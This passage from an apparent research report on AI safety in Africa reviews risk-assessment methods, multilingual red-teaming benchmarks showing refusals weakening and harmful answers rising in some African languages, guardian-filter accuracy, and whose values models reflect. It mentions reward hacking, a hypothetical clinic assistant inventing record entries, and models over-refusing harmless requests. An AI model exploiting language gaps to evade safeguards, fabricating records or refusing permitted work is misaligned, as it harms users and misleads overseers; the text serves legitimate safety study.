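- Reference class forecasting starts from similar past events and adjusts for what is new about AI. Analysts could begin with outbreaks that health workers recognised late.
- Structured expert elicitation asks specialists for probabilities and gives more weight to those who did well on test questions with known answers. AI specialists could estimate how often the model errs, and African doctors could estimate what would follow.
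- Scenario planning describes several possible futures and checks whether a planned response would work in each, for instance during an outbreak in a week without power.
- System-theoretic process analysis treats an accident as a failure of control. Analysts map how the nurse, the supervisor, the ministry and the developer can correct one another, and look for corrections that would come too late.

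Ireri and colleagues recommend that organisations with little money start with past cases and scenarios, which they can study through desk research. Researchers would then study in depth only the risks that look severe. They say these methods can work "without scientific rigor", but a company could easily dismiss results produced that way. Forecasting from past cases also works worst when data are scarce or a system is new, and both may be true in Africa.

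They recommend process analysis for countries with weak state institutions, together with a discount for the chance that nobody acts on a warning. The method is expensive and needs analysts who know the system well, so the places that need it most may struggle to afford it. It does lead to one useful and inexpensive recommendation, that designers should make systems fail safely when nobody is watching. Many safety plans rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes, and a lost connection or a power cut can prevent that. An assistant could, for example, hide its recommended dose until the warnings had loaded too.

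Where connectivity is poor, AI can also harm people who never go online. They may hear AI-written rumours on the radio, or lose aid because an agency abroad used AI to decide who qualified. A survey of a chatbot's users would miss them. Ireri and colleagues suggest holding workshops in person and tracing how these indirect harms reach people. For countries in conflict, they recommend combining several methods and taking account of local grievances and armed factions. They also propose testing whether a model will write incitement tailored to local ethnic or political divisions.

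OpenAI takes a different approach to manipulation. Fortune (2025) reported in April that the company would deal with it through its terms of service and by monitoring how people use released models. In its newer framework, OpenAI likewise says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This is reasonable, because the effect of propaganda depends on an audience that no laboratory can reproduce. But OpenAI can monitor only its own services, not what a radio presenter reads out or what someone does with another developer's open-weight model on a private computer. The but-for test is also hard to pass here, since Rwandan broadcasters incited mass killing in 1994 without any AI.

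For some tests, money is a smaller obstacle than Ireri and colleagues suggest. They estimate that a project needing 50 million tokens (fragments of text) from a leading commercial model could cost $6,000 a month at $10 per million tokens. At that price, the monthly cost would be $500, and $6,000 would cover a year. Staff and fieldwork would probably cost more than the tokens. Running a model on one's own equipment is more expensive. They estimate that the hardware costs $4,500 to $9,000 for a mid-sized open-weight model and $40,000 to $300,000 or more for the largest ones.

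Ireri and colleagues recommend several ways to save money. Inspect, a free program from Britain's AI Security Institute, lets researchers vary the language or conditions of a test without building it from scratch. A small model can sort the routine answers and pass only the difficult ones to an expensive model. Researchers can also compress a large model to run on cheaper hardware, but compression may change its behaviour, so they should check any important finding on the original. Where local data are missing, Ireri and colleagues suggest using a frontier model to invent African scenarios cheaply, though the model may leave out conditions that were missing from its training.

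Lack of time can limit safety testing as much as lack of money. A careful study that collects new data from clinics may finish after the ministry has bought the system, while a quick one may have to rely on stand-ins for local conditions and miss what makes those conditions different.

### Whether misalignment differs by region

In most of the pathways above, AI makes an existing weakness worse. Ireri and colleagues also ask whether models used in Africa could become misaligned in ways that don't occur elsewhere. They conclude that using models in Africa is more likely to expose failures that could occur anywhere than to cause failures unique to the continent.

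They argue this by taking each part of training in turn. Developers adjust a model to get the best score on some measure, and the mathematics of this is the same everywhere. If the measure is a poor stand-in for the real aim, the model may learn to raise its score without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. This can happen in Lagos or London. Developers everywhere also use the same basic model designs. These can lead to goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that matched the intended one during training and keeps pursuing it in situations where the two differ.

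Data differ between regions, but Ireri and colleagues treat African and Western data as overlapping samples of general human behaviour. They attribute a model's failures on African data to ordinary distributional shift, the gap between the conditions a model is trained in and those it is used in. By the same reasoning, they hold that fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to local needs, changes how the model behaves but adds no new kind of failure.

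Local conditions could expose a universal failure. Suppose developers reward an AI clinic assistant for completing patient records, and it learns to fill gaps with plausible guesses. In a hospital with full records, it guesses in one consultation out of 1,000. In a clinic where half the fields are blank, it guesses in one out of 20. The mechanism is the same in both places, but the clinic's patients face fifty times the risk of a guessed entry.

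The argument is convincing about mechanisms, but it can't show how often they cause failures in different places. A regulator in Kigali needs to know that rate, and Ireri and colleagues present no experiment that measures it. The argument also barely addresses disagreements over what a model should aim for.

In their example of misalignment, a model's safeguards fail in some languages, and somebody uses it to design a toxic biological agent in a region with weak oversight and overstretched hospitals. This is at least as much a case of misuse as of misalignment. The user could also be in Europe, so better tests in Africa alone would not prevent this misuse.

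If Ireri and colleagues are right, there is little case for a separate African science of alignment or for an African version of every test for deception. If a London laboratory catches a model deceiving its users, that finding matters in Lagos too. But there is a stronger case for including African conditions in everyone's tests, because a fault that first appears in a Rwandan clinic may also exist unnoticed in rural Montana. Developers would then have a reason to pay for such tests even if they had no African customers.

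Testers can do some of the work anywhere. An engineer in London can cut the connection halfway through an answer or delete half the fields in a patient's record. But she needs people in Rwanda to tell her which fields are usually blank and what nurses do when the screen freezes, and to check what happens to the patients.

### Measuring portability

Researchers could measure how well safety results carry over from the laboratory to clinics. They could give one AI medical assistant the same 500 cases under laboratory conditions, with a connection that drops, with incomplete records, and with nurses instead of specialists reading the answers. They would compare how often each arrangement led to dangerous treatment. A ministry could rely on the original test for those conditions if the rate hardly changed, but if it rose tenfold, the company's safety claim would not hold for the clinics. Nurses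 should also treat the same cases without the assistant, so that researchers could see whether using it improved or worsened treatment.

The researchers should also repeat the test in poor rural clinics outside Africa. If the same failures appeared in Bolivia, testers would do better to classify settings by electricity, staffing and records than by continent.

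## Model safety in African languages

In 2026, several teams gave models harmful requests in English and in up to ten African languages. The models usually refused less often in the African languages. This didn't always lead to more harmful answers, because the models often gave no sensible answer.

### Why refusals learned in English may not carry over

Developers do most of their safety training in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies of how well the effects of this training carry over to low-resource languages, which have little digital text or speech for training and testing. Models are trained on far less Igbo than English, and few people rate their answers in Igbo. Refusals learned from English examples therefore have to carry over to Igbo requests, which happens only if the model processes an Igbo request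 much as it would the English equivalent.

How safety training fails depends on how much of a request the model understands. A model that understands the request well will probably recognise the danger and refuse. One that understands only part of it may comply without recognising the danger, and one that understands almost none of it may repeat the question or write about something else.

Adapting a model to another language can also make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. In one experiment in the review, this happened even when the extra training text was harmless. A team that trains an open-weight model on Wolof should therefore repeat the safety tests afterwards, including the English ones.

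### Telling safety from incomprehension

In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) compared model safety in English with safety in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares many words with English. They compiled 400 harmful requests, more than half new and about Nigerian situations, and gave each request to six models in all three languages. Two native speakers of each language rated the answers for harm and for whether the model had understood the request. The published rates come from a sample of 2,160 answers, or 120 for each model in each language.

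Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model, gave harmful answers to 13% of requests in English, 28% in Pidgin and 1% in Yoruba. It understood 99% of the English requests, 87% of the Pidgin ones and only 8% of the Yoruba ones, so the low rate of harmful answers in Yoruba doesn't show that the model was safer in that language. The Pidgin result is more worrying, because the model understood most requests and still gave harmful answers more often than in English.

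GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, refused 47% of the English requests but only 1% of the Yoruba ones, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba. The raters judged that it understood 72% of the Yoruba requests and just 50% of the English ones, which is hard to believe. They may have counted some of its English refusals as failures to understand. Comprehension scores are useful, but they too depend on human judgement.

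A second benchmark, *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), accounts for incomprehension in its scoring. It tested models in Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili, isiXhosa and Yoruba. Native speakers corrected machine translations of an existing English set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The team added versions adapted to African settings and 343 new requests first written by people in Nigeria. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then labelled each answer to a harmful request as harmful, a refusal or a deflection. A deflection neither helps with the request nor refuses it, and usually means that the model misunderstood the request.

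Across the 16 models in TukaBench, the average refusal rate fell from 78% in English to 63% in six of the African languages. Harmful answers rose only from 16% to 17%, while deflections rose from 6% to 20%. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 gave harmful answers in up to 79% of cases in low-resource languages and fewer than 15% in widely used ones. The tests differ too much to show exactly how far the gap has narrowed, but the TukaBench average is much less alarming.

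Averages hide large differences between models, even models from the same company. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers 14% of the time in English and 33% in the African languages, while its larger Claude Opus 4.8 gave them 11% of the time in English and 8% in the African languages.

A model may deflect a request it understands. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 22% of the harmful requests in English, which it understands, so some of its deflections may be deliberate attempts to steer the user elsewhere. Better comprehension can also make a model more harmful. On the locally written Amharic requests, Grok 4.3 deflected far less often than the older Grok 3 but gave harmful answers more often, at 18% compared with 13%.

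Some models gave more harmful answers in English than in African languages. Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight Google model, showed this most clearly, giving harmful answers to 26% of the English requests and 16% of the African-language ones. It refused more often in the African languages and deflected about equally often, so incomprehension doesn't seem to explain the difference. Grok 4 showed a similar pattern but deflected somewhat more often in the African languages. In the Nigerian study, Gemini 2.0 Flash understood 92% of the Yoruba requests and gave harmful answers to 6%, compared with 13% in English. These rates correspond to roughly 7 and 16 answers, so the difference could be due to chance.

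### Whether the judge understands the answer

A model that labels answers may be weak in the same languages as the model it is judging. To check GPT-4.1's labels, Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers of each of six languages label five models' answers to the same 50 requests. The table gives the majority human label and how often GPT-4.1's label matched it.

| Language | Refused | Harmful answer | Deflected | Automatic judge agreed |
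|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 62% | 29% | 9% | 80% |
| Hausa | 43% | 48% | 10% | 70% |
| Chichewa | 36% | 42% | 22% | 66% |
| Yoruba | 27% | 34% | 39% | 61% |
| Igbo | 27% | 22% | 51% | 58% |
| Amharic | 15% | 22% | 63% | 57% |

The models gave fewer harmful answers in Amharic than in Swahili, but this does not show that they were safer in Amharic. They refused four times as often in Swahili, and their Amharic answers mostly missed the point. Akinode and colleagues suspect that Amharic's script is the cause, because the language has more digital text than several of the others. Language models break the Ge'ez script into many more fragments than Latin letters, which may make it harder to process.

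Agreement between AI judges and native speakers was lowest in the languages where models deflected most. Newer judges were only slightly better overall, with Gemini 3.5 agreeing with the native speakers 70% of the time and Claude Opus 5 68%, compared with 65% for GPT-4.1. Both newer judges did worse than GPT-4.1 in Swahili.

The native speakers judged 33% of the answers in this sample harmful, whereas GPT-4.1 judged an average of about 18% harmful for the same five models across the full set of requests. The gap may exist because the 50 sampled requests were harder than the rest. But nobody repeated the human check in English, so the finding that harmful answers hardly increase outside English depends on GPT-4.1, which may make different mistakes in different languages.

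### African subjects in English

Translating a safety test doesn't change its subject matter. When Akinode and colleagues adapted the standard harmful requests to African places and institutions, the models gave harmful answers more often, even in English. GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers in English rose from 3% to 23%, and Claude Opus 4.8's rose from 2% to 11%. The adapted requests were also more detailed than the originals, so local content may not explain the whole increase.

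Some of the weakness therefore concerns African subjects rather than African languages. A Ghanaian who uses a chatbot only in English could encounter it, and a company would not find it by translating its American tests into Twi. In the Nigerian study, the models did worst on requests involving stereotypes about ethnic, religious and other groups, giving harmful answers to 44% of them in Pidgin. Recognising those answers as harmful takes some knowledge of Nigerian society as well as of the language.

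### Filters that check other models

Many companies add a guardian model, a separate program that reads a conversation and flags anything that breaks the rules. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight guardian models and seven general-purpose models doing the same job. The tests were built from questions that 155 doctors, teachers, lawyers and other specialists from six African countries had written for a Google project. GPT-5 turned the questions into rules, and two other models wrote conversations that followed or broke them. Google Translate then produced versions in ten languages: Akan, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Nyanja (another name for Chichewa), Swahili, isiXhosa, Yoruba and isiZulu.

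The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of violations a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A filter that caught 80 of 100 violations and raised 20 false alarms would score 80. DeepSeek-3.1, the best model in the African languages, scored 98 when the rules and conversations were in English and 81 when both were in an African language. NeMoGuard, an English-only filter, fell from 37 to 1. PolyGuard scored slightly higher in the African languages (61) than in English (58), though neither score is good.

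Eleven of the fifteen models did better when the rules stayed in English and only the conversation was in an African language. A bank in Accra might therefore get more reliable checks by writing its rules in English, even for customers who write in Akan.

Poor translation may explain part of the drop. Only four volunteers checked the translations, each reading 20 examples in one language. Abdullahi and colleagues used those checks to set a minimum quality score. In Igbo, 98 of the 388 test examples met it, and in Nyanja, 39 of 144 did, so the results for those two languages are much less certain than those for Swahili, where all 435 examples passed.

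### Results on newer models

The age of the tested models matters because developers replace models quickly. All six in the Nigerian study date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. The newest models in UbuntuGuard are open-weight models from 2025, and the commercial models in TukaBench range from the long-outdated GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.8, which also has successors.

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models. Its co-authors include Segun, lead author of the 2025 survey of African AI risks. The benchmark has about 1,000 test requests in each of ten languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu. Grok 3 wrote pairs of requests, one harmless and one harmful, about the same local situation, and native speakers checked and labelled them. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then scored the tested models' answers from 0 to 100 for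 how well they handled the risk and for language quality.

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97 | 99 | 86 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83 | 88 | 69 | 93 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 69 | 88 | 47 | 74 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55 | 77 | 46 | 74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 76 | 8 | 74 |

GPT-5.6 Luna almost closes the safety gap between English and the African languages, although the judge that scored it comes from the same company and might favour its style. Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, scores less than half as well in the African languages as in English. Small models like this one still matter after developers have moved on, because people can still download them and run them on cheap equipment. None of the four benchmarks includes the flagship models that the large American companies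 released in September 2026.

A model can recognise dangerous requests and still respond to them badly. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, a model adapted to African languages, had the best score among the open models (91) at sorting requests into safe and unsafe, but scored only 55 for handling the risk in its own answers. Azime and colleagues found that many models fail to help with harmful requests only because their answers are broken or incomplete, which they call incidental non-assistance. This offers little protection, since a user could ask again in English, and people with harmless questions get broken or incomplete answers too.

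### Mistranslated medicine

Most chatbot users do not want to harm anyone, and the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) says that one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health or wellness. Machine translations that turn antibiotics into insecticides, a case Orembo attributes to the panel, are therefore a more ordinary danger than a criminal asking for instructions. In a Hausa example from the review by Lemofouet and colleagues, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B presented toxic local products as safe for people.

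Tests of refusal would miss both errors. A patient who asks how to take an antibiotic needs an answer, so a model that refused would also have failed. The UN panel warns that models produce fluent text more easily than accurate text, and that users often take confident language as a sign of reliability. A nurse would notice a garbled instruction in Hausa but might miss a fluent one that named the wrong substance.

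The closest evidence in these benchmarks comes from TukaBench's harmless requests, which are designed to resemble its harmful ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 deflected 12% of them in English and 46% in each of Igbo, Chichewa and Yoruba. Models also refused many of them in every language. GPT-5.2 refused 72% in English, though it would refuse a much smaller share of ordinary questions, because those don't resemble harmful requests so closely.

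None of the four benchmarks measures how often models mistranslate prescriptions. An average translation score would be a poor substitute, since one wrong noun in a page of instructions could poison someone while hardly changing the average. In a better test, clinicians who speak both languages would mark only the errors that could change treatment, such as a wrong drug, dose or warning. The test would also need a comparison without translation, because the panel reports that health workers in poor areas provide better care with AI tools adapted to local languages.

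### Whether better models will close the gap

A common reply is that large developers will solve these problems as their models improve, without a separate African effort. GPT-5.6 Luna's results support this, as do those of GPT-5.2, which gave fewer harmful answers in the African languages than GPT-4o. General-purpose models also beat most specialised filters in UbuntuGuard, so a safety tool for each language may be unnecessary. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a technique that reduced harmful answers in low-resource languages by editing a small part of a model's weights, without further training. Companies are also adding languages. UN Geneva (2025) reports that Google Translate covered 249 languages, 60 of them African.

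Africa has more than 2,000 languages, and the benchmarks mostly cover the more widely spoken ones. The UN panel found that "most languages are either excluded or have much lower performance", as quoted in the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns*. Official support for a language doesn't guarantee usable translations. Abdullahi and colleagues dropped Tumbuka, which is spoken in Malawi, because Google's translations scored below 1 out of 100 on average. That score is so low that a technical fault may be partly to blame.

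Larger models aren't always better. When all the text was in an African language, the 120-billion-parameter version of one filter tested in UbuntuGuard scored 52, while the 20-billion-parameter version scored 78. A model could also become fluent in Yoruba and still mishandle requests about Nigerian ethnic politics, since models mishandle such requests in English too.

The reply is probably right about the best commercial models in languages such as Swahili. It is much less convincing for small open models and languages with little text, where local data can help substantially. Azime and colleagues further trained a small multilingual model on their examples, and its score for telling safe from unsafe requests in African languages rose from 76 to 87. A company in California could use the same examples, so the work doesn't have to produce a separate African model. Outside pressure may also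 have contributed to the improvements that the reply is based on. UN Geneva describes Google's announcement as a quiet victory for campaigners after two years of negotiations.

Even if developers do all the training, someone who speaks the language has to check whether it worked. This can be cheap. Akinode and colleagues paid 20 cents for each rating, so three ratings for each of the 1,500 answers in their human check would have cost about $900, not counting the researchers' time. The raters had to read violent and sexual material, as the Kenyan labellers did for OpenAI, but they read much less of it and were warned first. Azime and colleagues had a model write their harmful requests partly to spare people some of this exposure, but native speakers still had to read the results.

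## Whose values models are aligned to

A chatbot fluent in Igbo would still have to take a position when a user asked whether she should obey her parents. Developers shape that position at several points, often unintentionally, and African input would have a different effect at each one.

### Where values enter

A model learns much of how it gives advice from its training text, including self-help books and relationship forums, which are largely in English. More African text would give it other ways to reason about marriage or debt. But the University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) argues that individual consent cannot justify taking data and moving it abroad when the data also concern other people. For example, a woman who donates her savings club's messages also donates her neighbours' words. If developers needed the whole club's agreement, they might get less African text, at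 least for a while.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, suggests that most of the raters who compare a model's answers during training come from English-speaking, individualist societies, but gives no figures. Hiring more Nigerian raters might change little by itself. If 5% of raters are Nigerian and they disagree with everyone else, a system that learns the average preference will mostly learn everyone else's. The Nigerian ratings would have more influence if the developer used them separately, such as for questions from Nigerian users.

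Written principles can have a wider effect, because one sentence may influence millions of answers. An African co-author of those principles might add that a model should ask who else a decision affects before it advises on a family matter. Jeripity Venkata links the emphasis on autonomy in Claude's advice to Anthropic's written principles. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 emphasized autonomy to almost the same degree, so Anthropic's principles can't be the whole explanation.

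African input into tests changes what developers notice. *AfriStereo* (2025) began with open-ended surveys in Senegal, Kenya and Nigeria and produced a list of 1,163 stereotypes about groups such as the Luo, Kikuyu and Serer. The surveys are a form of public input, but into a test rather than the principles a model follows.

In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), people scored eight models' answers out of 8. The average was 3.1, and it fell to 2.4 when the prompts were in Igbo. AfriqueQwen 14B, from a family of models adapted to African languages, scored 3.0 in Igbo, above the average but well below the 4.4 of Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.0 Flash.

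### Comparing models with survey answers

In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) put 144 questions from the World Values Survey to eight models. The survey's latest round covered more than 1,000 people in each of 66 countries and regions. For every question, the model gave each possible answer a percentage, and the researchers scored how closely those percentages matched a country's actual survey results, with 1 being a perfect match.

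DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.79 for Egypt. On a question with four ordered answers, this puts its opinion about a third of a step from American opinion and two-thirds of a step from Egyptian opinion. The average of all countries' answers would have matched Egypt and Libya better than the model did. The model scored almost as well for Chile as for the United States, and only 0.82 for China, so "American values" is too simple a description of its bias.

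A developer might try to solve this by telling the model where the user lives. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 questions from the same survey and 13 combinations of country and language, including some for Egypt, Morocco and Kenya. They measured the distance between a model's answer and the country's answers, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. The table shows the original distance and how much of it each wording removed. A negative number means the model's answers moved further from the country's.

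| Model | Original distance | "I am from…" | "Answer as if you are from…" | "How would someone from… answer?" | The last wording, Egypt, Jordan and Morocco only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
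| Jais-2-8B (built for Arabic) | – | – | – | – | −0.02 |

Three of the four large models were better at predicting a country's answers than at adjusting their own answers to match when a user named her country. Adjusting less may be sensible, since a Kenyan user may disagree with most Kenyans. The predictions were best on religion and weak on democracy and trust in institutions. In the Arab countries, Jais did worse than every general model, but it is also small, so the cause may be its size rather than its regional focus.

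Each model gave a single answer per question, so it couldn't match a divided country perfectly. If 60% of Egyptians said yes and 40% said no, a model that answered yes would still be at a distance of 0.4. The Kenyan comparison also includes only people interviewed in English, who may differ from those interviewed in other languages.

Translation doesn't reliably fix this either. Liu and colleagues found that asking in a country's own language usually brought a model closer to its people's opinions, but none of the eight languages they tested originated in Africa. Wedgwood and colleagues found that translation alone made three of the four models slightly worse. A company that translates its chatbot into Hausa therefore can't assume that its advice will suit people in Kano.

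Jeripity Venkata studied models' advice instead of survey answers, but with weaker measurements. Three models responded to ten dilemmas about family, work and health, and two other AI models scored the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Nigeria, the only African country among the ten countries studied, had the widest gap between the advice and local values, at 1.85 points compared with an average of 0.76.

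That gap is unreliable, because the figure for local values comes from one survey question per dilemma and the questions seem to be mislabelled. Jeripity Venkata uses question 75 for views on women's careers and question 71 for deference to authority, while Wedgwood and colleagues list both under trust in institutions. The scores for the advice don't depend on those questions, and averaged 4.2 when the user named no country and 3.8 when she said she was from Nigeria. The models seem to have adjusted a little but remained individualist, although the AI judges also knew the country, which may have affected the scores they gave.

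This kind of research also treats each question separately, a weakness that *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) identifies. A model could match Kenya's average on every question while combining opinions that hardly any Kenyan holds together. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well models simulate human answers, has better African data, including 213 questions that the polling organisation Afrobarometer asked in 39 countries. These are mostly about politics and the economy, though, and would reveal less about family duty. Researchers could better find out whether Nigerians want different advice by showing them two answers to the same dilemma and asking which they prefer.

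### The relational alternative

Some African writers think the problem starts with what AI ethics assumes a person is. Birhane's doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), argues that the dominant tradition puts rationality first, and that ethics should prioritize relationships and pay attention to context and history. Ubuntu is one of its examples. Mail & Guardian's *Ubuntu must guide artificial intelligence before artificial intelligence guides us* (2026) summarizes ubuntu with the usual phrase, *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu* ("a person is a person through other people"), and proposes it as the moral framework for AI in South Africa.

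Sabelo Mhlambi applied ubuntu to AI governance in a Harvard discussion paper. According to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, Mhlambi wants AI to serve social harmony and progress as well as human dignity, and holds that people are free to make their own choices. In an interview summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, he contrasted ubuntu with systems that optimise for efficiency, and was willing to accept slower development to put people and communities first.

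The philosopher Thaddeus Metz presents ubuntu as a moral theory that can be compared with Kant's or with utilitarianism. Its central aim is harmonious relationships. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises a talk in which Metz discussed a choice between saving one's mother and saving a stranger. Ubuntu favours the mother because of the long communal tie with her. This supports the same intuition as Western theories, but for a different reason. Metz thinks ubuntu deserves consideration alongside those theories, though he doesn't claim that this reasoning makes it better.

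Relational ethics and an ethic of individual consent can lead to different verdicts on a practice that everyone has agreed to. Suppose a lending app offers cheaper loans to borrowers whose cousins freely agree to chase them for late payments. There is little to object to on grounds of individual consent, but under a relational ethic it would be wrong to turn relatives into debt collectors, and the damage to the family would count as a harm in itself.

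### A family's medical decision

Imagine that a woman in Durban tells a chatbot that her mother has breast cancer. A surgeon has offered an operation in ten days. The mother's brothers want the family to meet first, and they don't want anyone to tell their sister how serious her illness is. The daughter asks what she should do.

An individualist answer would start from the mother's right to know her diagnosis and make the decision herself. On this view, the daughter should make sure the surgeon speaks to her mother directly, and the uncles' opinions matter if the mother wants to hear them.

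A relational answer would include questions about who will look after the mother, who will pay for transport, and whom she usually turns to in a crisis. It might include a suggestion to hold a family meeting that weekend, with the mother present and a nurse to explain the illness, so that the uncles can support the operation instead of resenting it afterwards. Their fear of losing their sister would count as a reason in its own right. Both answers should include a warning that delay may be dangerous because the tumour can keep growing.

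The two approaches differ more if the mother refuses the operation. An individualist would treat her refusal as final. A relational adviser might say that she owes the people who depend on her a serious conversation first, though on Mhlambi's view she would presumably remain free to refuse.

A crude relational answer would tell the daughter to obey her uncles, and such an answer can score well on a value survey. In one of Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas, a doctor recommends a therapist to someone with severe anxiety, but the person's family, fearing shame, says not to go. The Nigerian target was 1.09 on the five-point scale, so only strongly collectivist advice, presumably to do as the family wished, would have counted as a match.

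### Whose ubuntu, and which majority

*Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) describes ubuntu as moral beliefs that "define the African way of life", which is far too broad. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, Egyptian and Libyan opinions were close to each other and to Jordan's. A woman in Cairo may base her family duties on Islam, and a man in Accra may base his on Akan tradition or his church's teaching. The daughter in Durban may know the Zulu saying by heart and still prefer the individualist answer.

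Relational values are not only African. In *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, Kan, He and colleagues (2026) found that Western models gave priority to ideas such as "Autonomy" and Chinese models to ideas such as "Harmony". Chatham House, a research institute in London, describes the contrast as individual autonomy against social control, which is less favourable to China. A family can be harmonious because everyone has talked or because nobody dares to complain, and counting words like "harmony" would not distinguish the two. The overlap with other traditions weakens the claim that AI needs ubuntu in particular, but it makes relational principles easier to justify to users outside Africa.

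There is also a danger that people will invoke ubuntu without changing anything in practice. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026), which uses ubuntu to rethink trust in AI, calls earlier AI writing on the subject somewhat superficial. Nyamnjoh and Timcke warn in Africa Is a Country that at its weakest, the appeal to ubuntu is romantic and leaves politics undisturbed. A company could add the word to its principles without changing any of its models' answers. Advocates could guard against this by specifying cases, like the lending app, in which ubuntu would require a different answer.

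Majority opinion is a harder problem. Some of the questions Wedgwood and colleagues used are about tolerance of stigmatised groups. In a country where most people are hostile to gay people, a model would score better on these questions by giving hostile answers. Wedgwood and colleagues say that survey answers are not a social ideal. Ubuntu doesn't settle the matter, since one person may invoke the community against a gay relative while another says that a family that throws out its son has failed him. Supporters of South Africa's 2006 law allowing same-sex marriage can call it African, and so can supporters of Uganda's 2023 law, which punishes gay sex with life imprisonment.

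Governments have their own reasons to appeal to culture. In *AI "Ethics Shopping" and "Governance Shrinking" in Africa*, Nkwo and Adamu (2024) suggest that African governments and Western-led companies may be "ethics shopping", or picking principles that suit positions they already hold. The main remedy the paper proposes is to nationalise data, which would give the same governments more power. A ministry that wants a chatbot to "respect our culture" might want it to address elders politely, or to refuse to explain how to organise a protest. The second request protects officials from citizens, even if the ministry calls it culture.

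### Three ways to set a model's values

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel warns that building AI around a single moral doctrine would impose it on people who disagree. He looks instead for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. His warning applies to ubuntu as much as to individualism. It is relevant to three possible policies: one standard for everyone, values that vary by country, or shared limits that leave room for local choice.

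Suppose a nineteen-year-old in Kampala tells a chatbot that he is gay and that his father suspects it. He asks whether something is wrong with him and whether he should confess.

Under one universal standard, a model would tell him the same thing it tells a teenager in Toronto, that nothing is wrong with him. The practical advice would differ, because Ugandan law makes disclosure dangerous. The standard protects him, but it could serve the family in Durban badly if the people writing it in California assumed that patients make medical decisions alone. They could include relational principles, but a small group would still choose them for everyone.

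The best argument for varying a model's values by country is that people in a democracy can hold their government to account, but have no vote in an AI company. Varying values this way might produce better advice in Durban, if most South Africans do want families involved. In Kampala, a model that followed the majority or the government might tell the young man that he was ill and should confess. It would also fail a Ugandan mother who wanted to support her gay son. National borders are also a poor guide to values, and a Ugandan student could get one answer at university in Cape Town and the opposite one back in Uganda.

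Shared limits would rule out some answers everywhere. A model could never call the young man diseased, pass on what he had said, or recommend something likely to get him hurt. Within those limits, Ugandan counsellors could shape the advice. They might suggest that he speak to a trusted aunt first, or wait until he no longer depends on his father's money. In Durban, the limit might be that nobody withholds the diagnosis from the mother if she wants to know it, and the family's custom could determine the uncles' role. Chatham House similarly suggests an "overlapping consensus" within a human rights framework, in which people would agree on rules for different reasons, much as Metz's ubuntu and its Western rivals lead to the same conclusion about saving one's mother.

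People would then argue about where the limits should be. Many of the Ugandan legislators who voted for the 2023 law would reject the limits above, so the consensus would not include everybody. A useful test from the philosopher John Rawls is to consider which rules people would choose if they didn't know whose place in society they would occupy. Someone who might turn out to be the young man would have a very strong reason to want these limits, and would lose little by them if they turned out to be his father. The test gives much less guidance on how large a part the uncles in Durban should play, which is a good reason to leave that to local choice. It also works badly if the people applying it know nothing about fathers in Kampala, so Africans would need to help draft the limits as well as the local advice.

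It also matters who makes the local choice. Users can often make it themselves, without relying on a ministry or a national average. A chatbot could ask the daughter whether her mother likes to decide such things alone or with her brothers. The answer would be far more useful than knowing that the daughter comes from South Africa.

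## What a right to develop AI would be

Tanzanians could build their own model instead of waiting for foreign companies to improve the advice their chatbots give patients. People who defend that option sometimes call it a right to develop AI. They could mean that Tanzanians are permitted to build the model, that others must not stop them, or that someone must help them. A good argument for one of these claims may not support the other two.

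### Liberty, protection and help

In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld separated meanings like these by asking who owes what to whom. In his scheme, a person has a liberty to do something if she has no duty to refrain from it. Her liberty puts no duty on anyone else. Two people who see a banknote on an empty pavement are each at liberty to pick it up, and neither wrongs the other by getting there first. A claim, by contrast, always comes with someone else's duty, as a bank's claim to repayment comes with the borrower's duty to repay.

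Imagine an engineer in Dodoma who wants to train a model:

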